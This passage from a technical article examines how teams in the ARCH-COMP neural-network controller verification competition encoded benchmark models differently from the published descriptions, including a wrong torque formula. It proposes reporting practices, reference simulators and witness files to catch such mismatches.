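- In 2024, the CROWN-Reach team noted that for one cart controller the competition had used the torque 22(y − 0.5), where y is the network's output, while the problem description gives 11y. If y is 0.5, the first formula gives no torque and the second gives 5.5. The 2025 and 2026 reports still print 11y, without the note.

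The teams disclosed all of these differences, but a reader has to look for them in footnotes, captions and tool descriptions. The last one is an error in the published problem description, so a newcomer who followed it exactly would verify a different cart model from everyone else.

### What the competition checks

In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported results from the developers' own computers. A shared server replaced these the following year (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*). *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes the current procedure. Each team uploads its tool with scripts and a list of its dependencies. The server runs the package in an isolated environment and returns the verdicts, plots and a log. The team checks the results, fixes any errors and resubmits if necessary. The code and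 results then go into a public archive.

This procedure lets people rerun an old result years later and inspect the model that produced it, but no step compares that model with the benchmark. In the *ARCH-COMP’25 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Ladner (2025) judged all five tools repeatable, including immrax, whose verdict on the pendulum contradicts that of the other four.

Several simple reporting practices would expose a changed model, but the published procedure requires few of them:

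| Practice | What it would have exposed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish code that others can rerun | any changed model, if someone reads the code | part of the procedure |
| State the equations that the tool encodes | VenMAS's trained networks | left to each team |
| State an error bound for every replaced term | the missing bounds in VenMAS's proofs | not required |
| State the time step and how the controller acts | immrax's continuous feedback, VenMAS's unknown step length on the cart | left to each team |
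| State the starting set and confidence level beside the verdict | CORA's smaller set, GoTube's 90% | no common rule |
| Simulate the benchmark's own equations | immrax's counterexample, which should not recur | some teams do it |

Of these checks, simulation takes the least effort among those that do not rely on the team's own description of its model. CORA already begins most problems with random simulations. If one breaks the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed sets. JuliaReach's developers do the same.

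The check works only if the simulator implements the benchmark rather than the tool's version of it. immrax's developers simulated their counterexample, but with continuous feedback, so the result matched their verdict. With the torque held for 0.05 seconds, the same starting state would have met the requirement, as the four proofs guarantee. The organisers could automate this check by supplying one reference simulator per problem and replaying every reported counterexample in it.

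A "proved" verdict comes without a trajectory to replay. If the tool outputs reachable sets, the organisers could compare them with simulations of the benchmark, as Sidrane and colleagues did for OVERT. This comparison could sometimes reveal that a proof is unsupported even though its conclusion is true, which testing the property alone would miss. For a tool like VenMAS, which computes no reachable sets, the organisers can test only the property.

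In the software verification competition SV-COMP, tools produce files called witnesses, which record a failing run or the key facts behind a proof in a form that other programs can check. *Verification Witnesses from Verification Tools (SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) is an archive of the witnesses from that year's contest. ARCH-COMP has no equivalent for neural controllers.

The 2025 and 2026 reports propose a step in this direction, a single file that would specify the feedback connection, the control period and the requirement. Organisers currently distribute the equations as program code and the requirements as plain text, and each team connects the parts itself. The proposal is mainly meant to make it easier to run benchmarks automatically. ARCH-COMP's category for systems with piecewise-linear equations already uses a standard format for its secret benchmarks, which the organisers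 add just before the evaluation. A tool that read the proposed file would have to implement sample-and-hold or report that it could not. However, it could still replace a sine internally after reading the file, so the organisers would also need to ask for an error bound.
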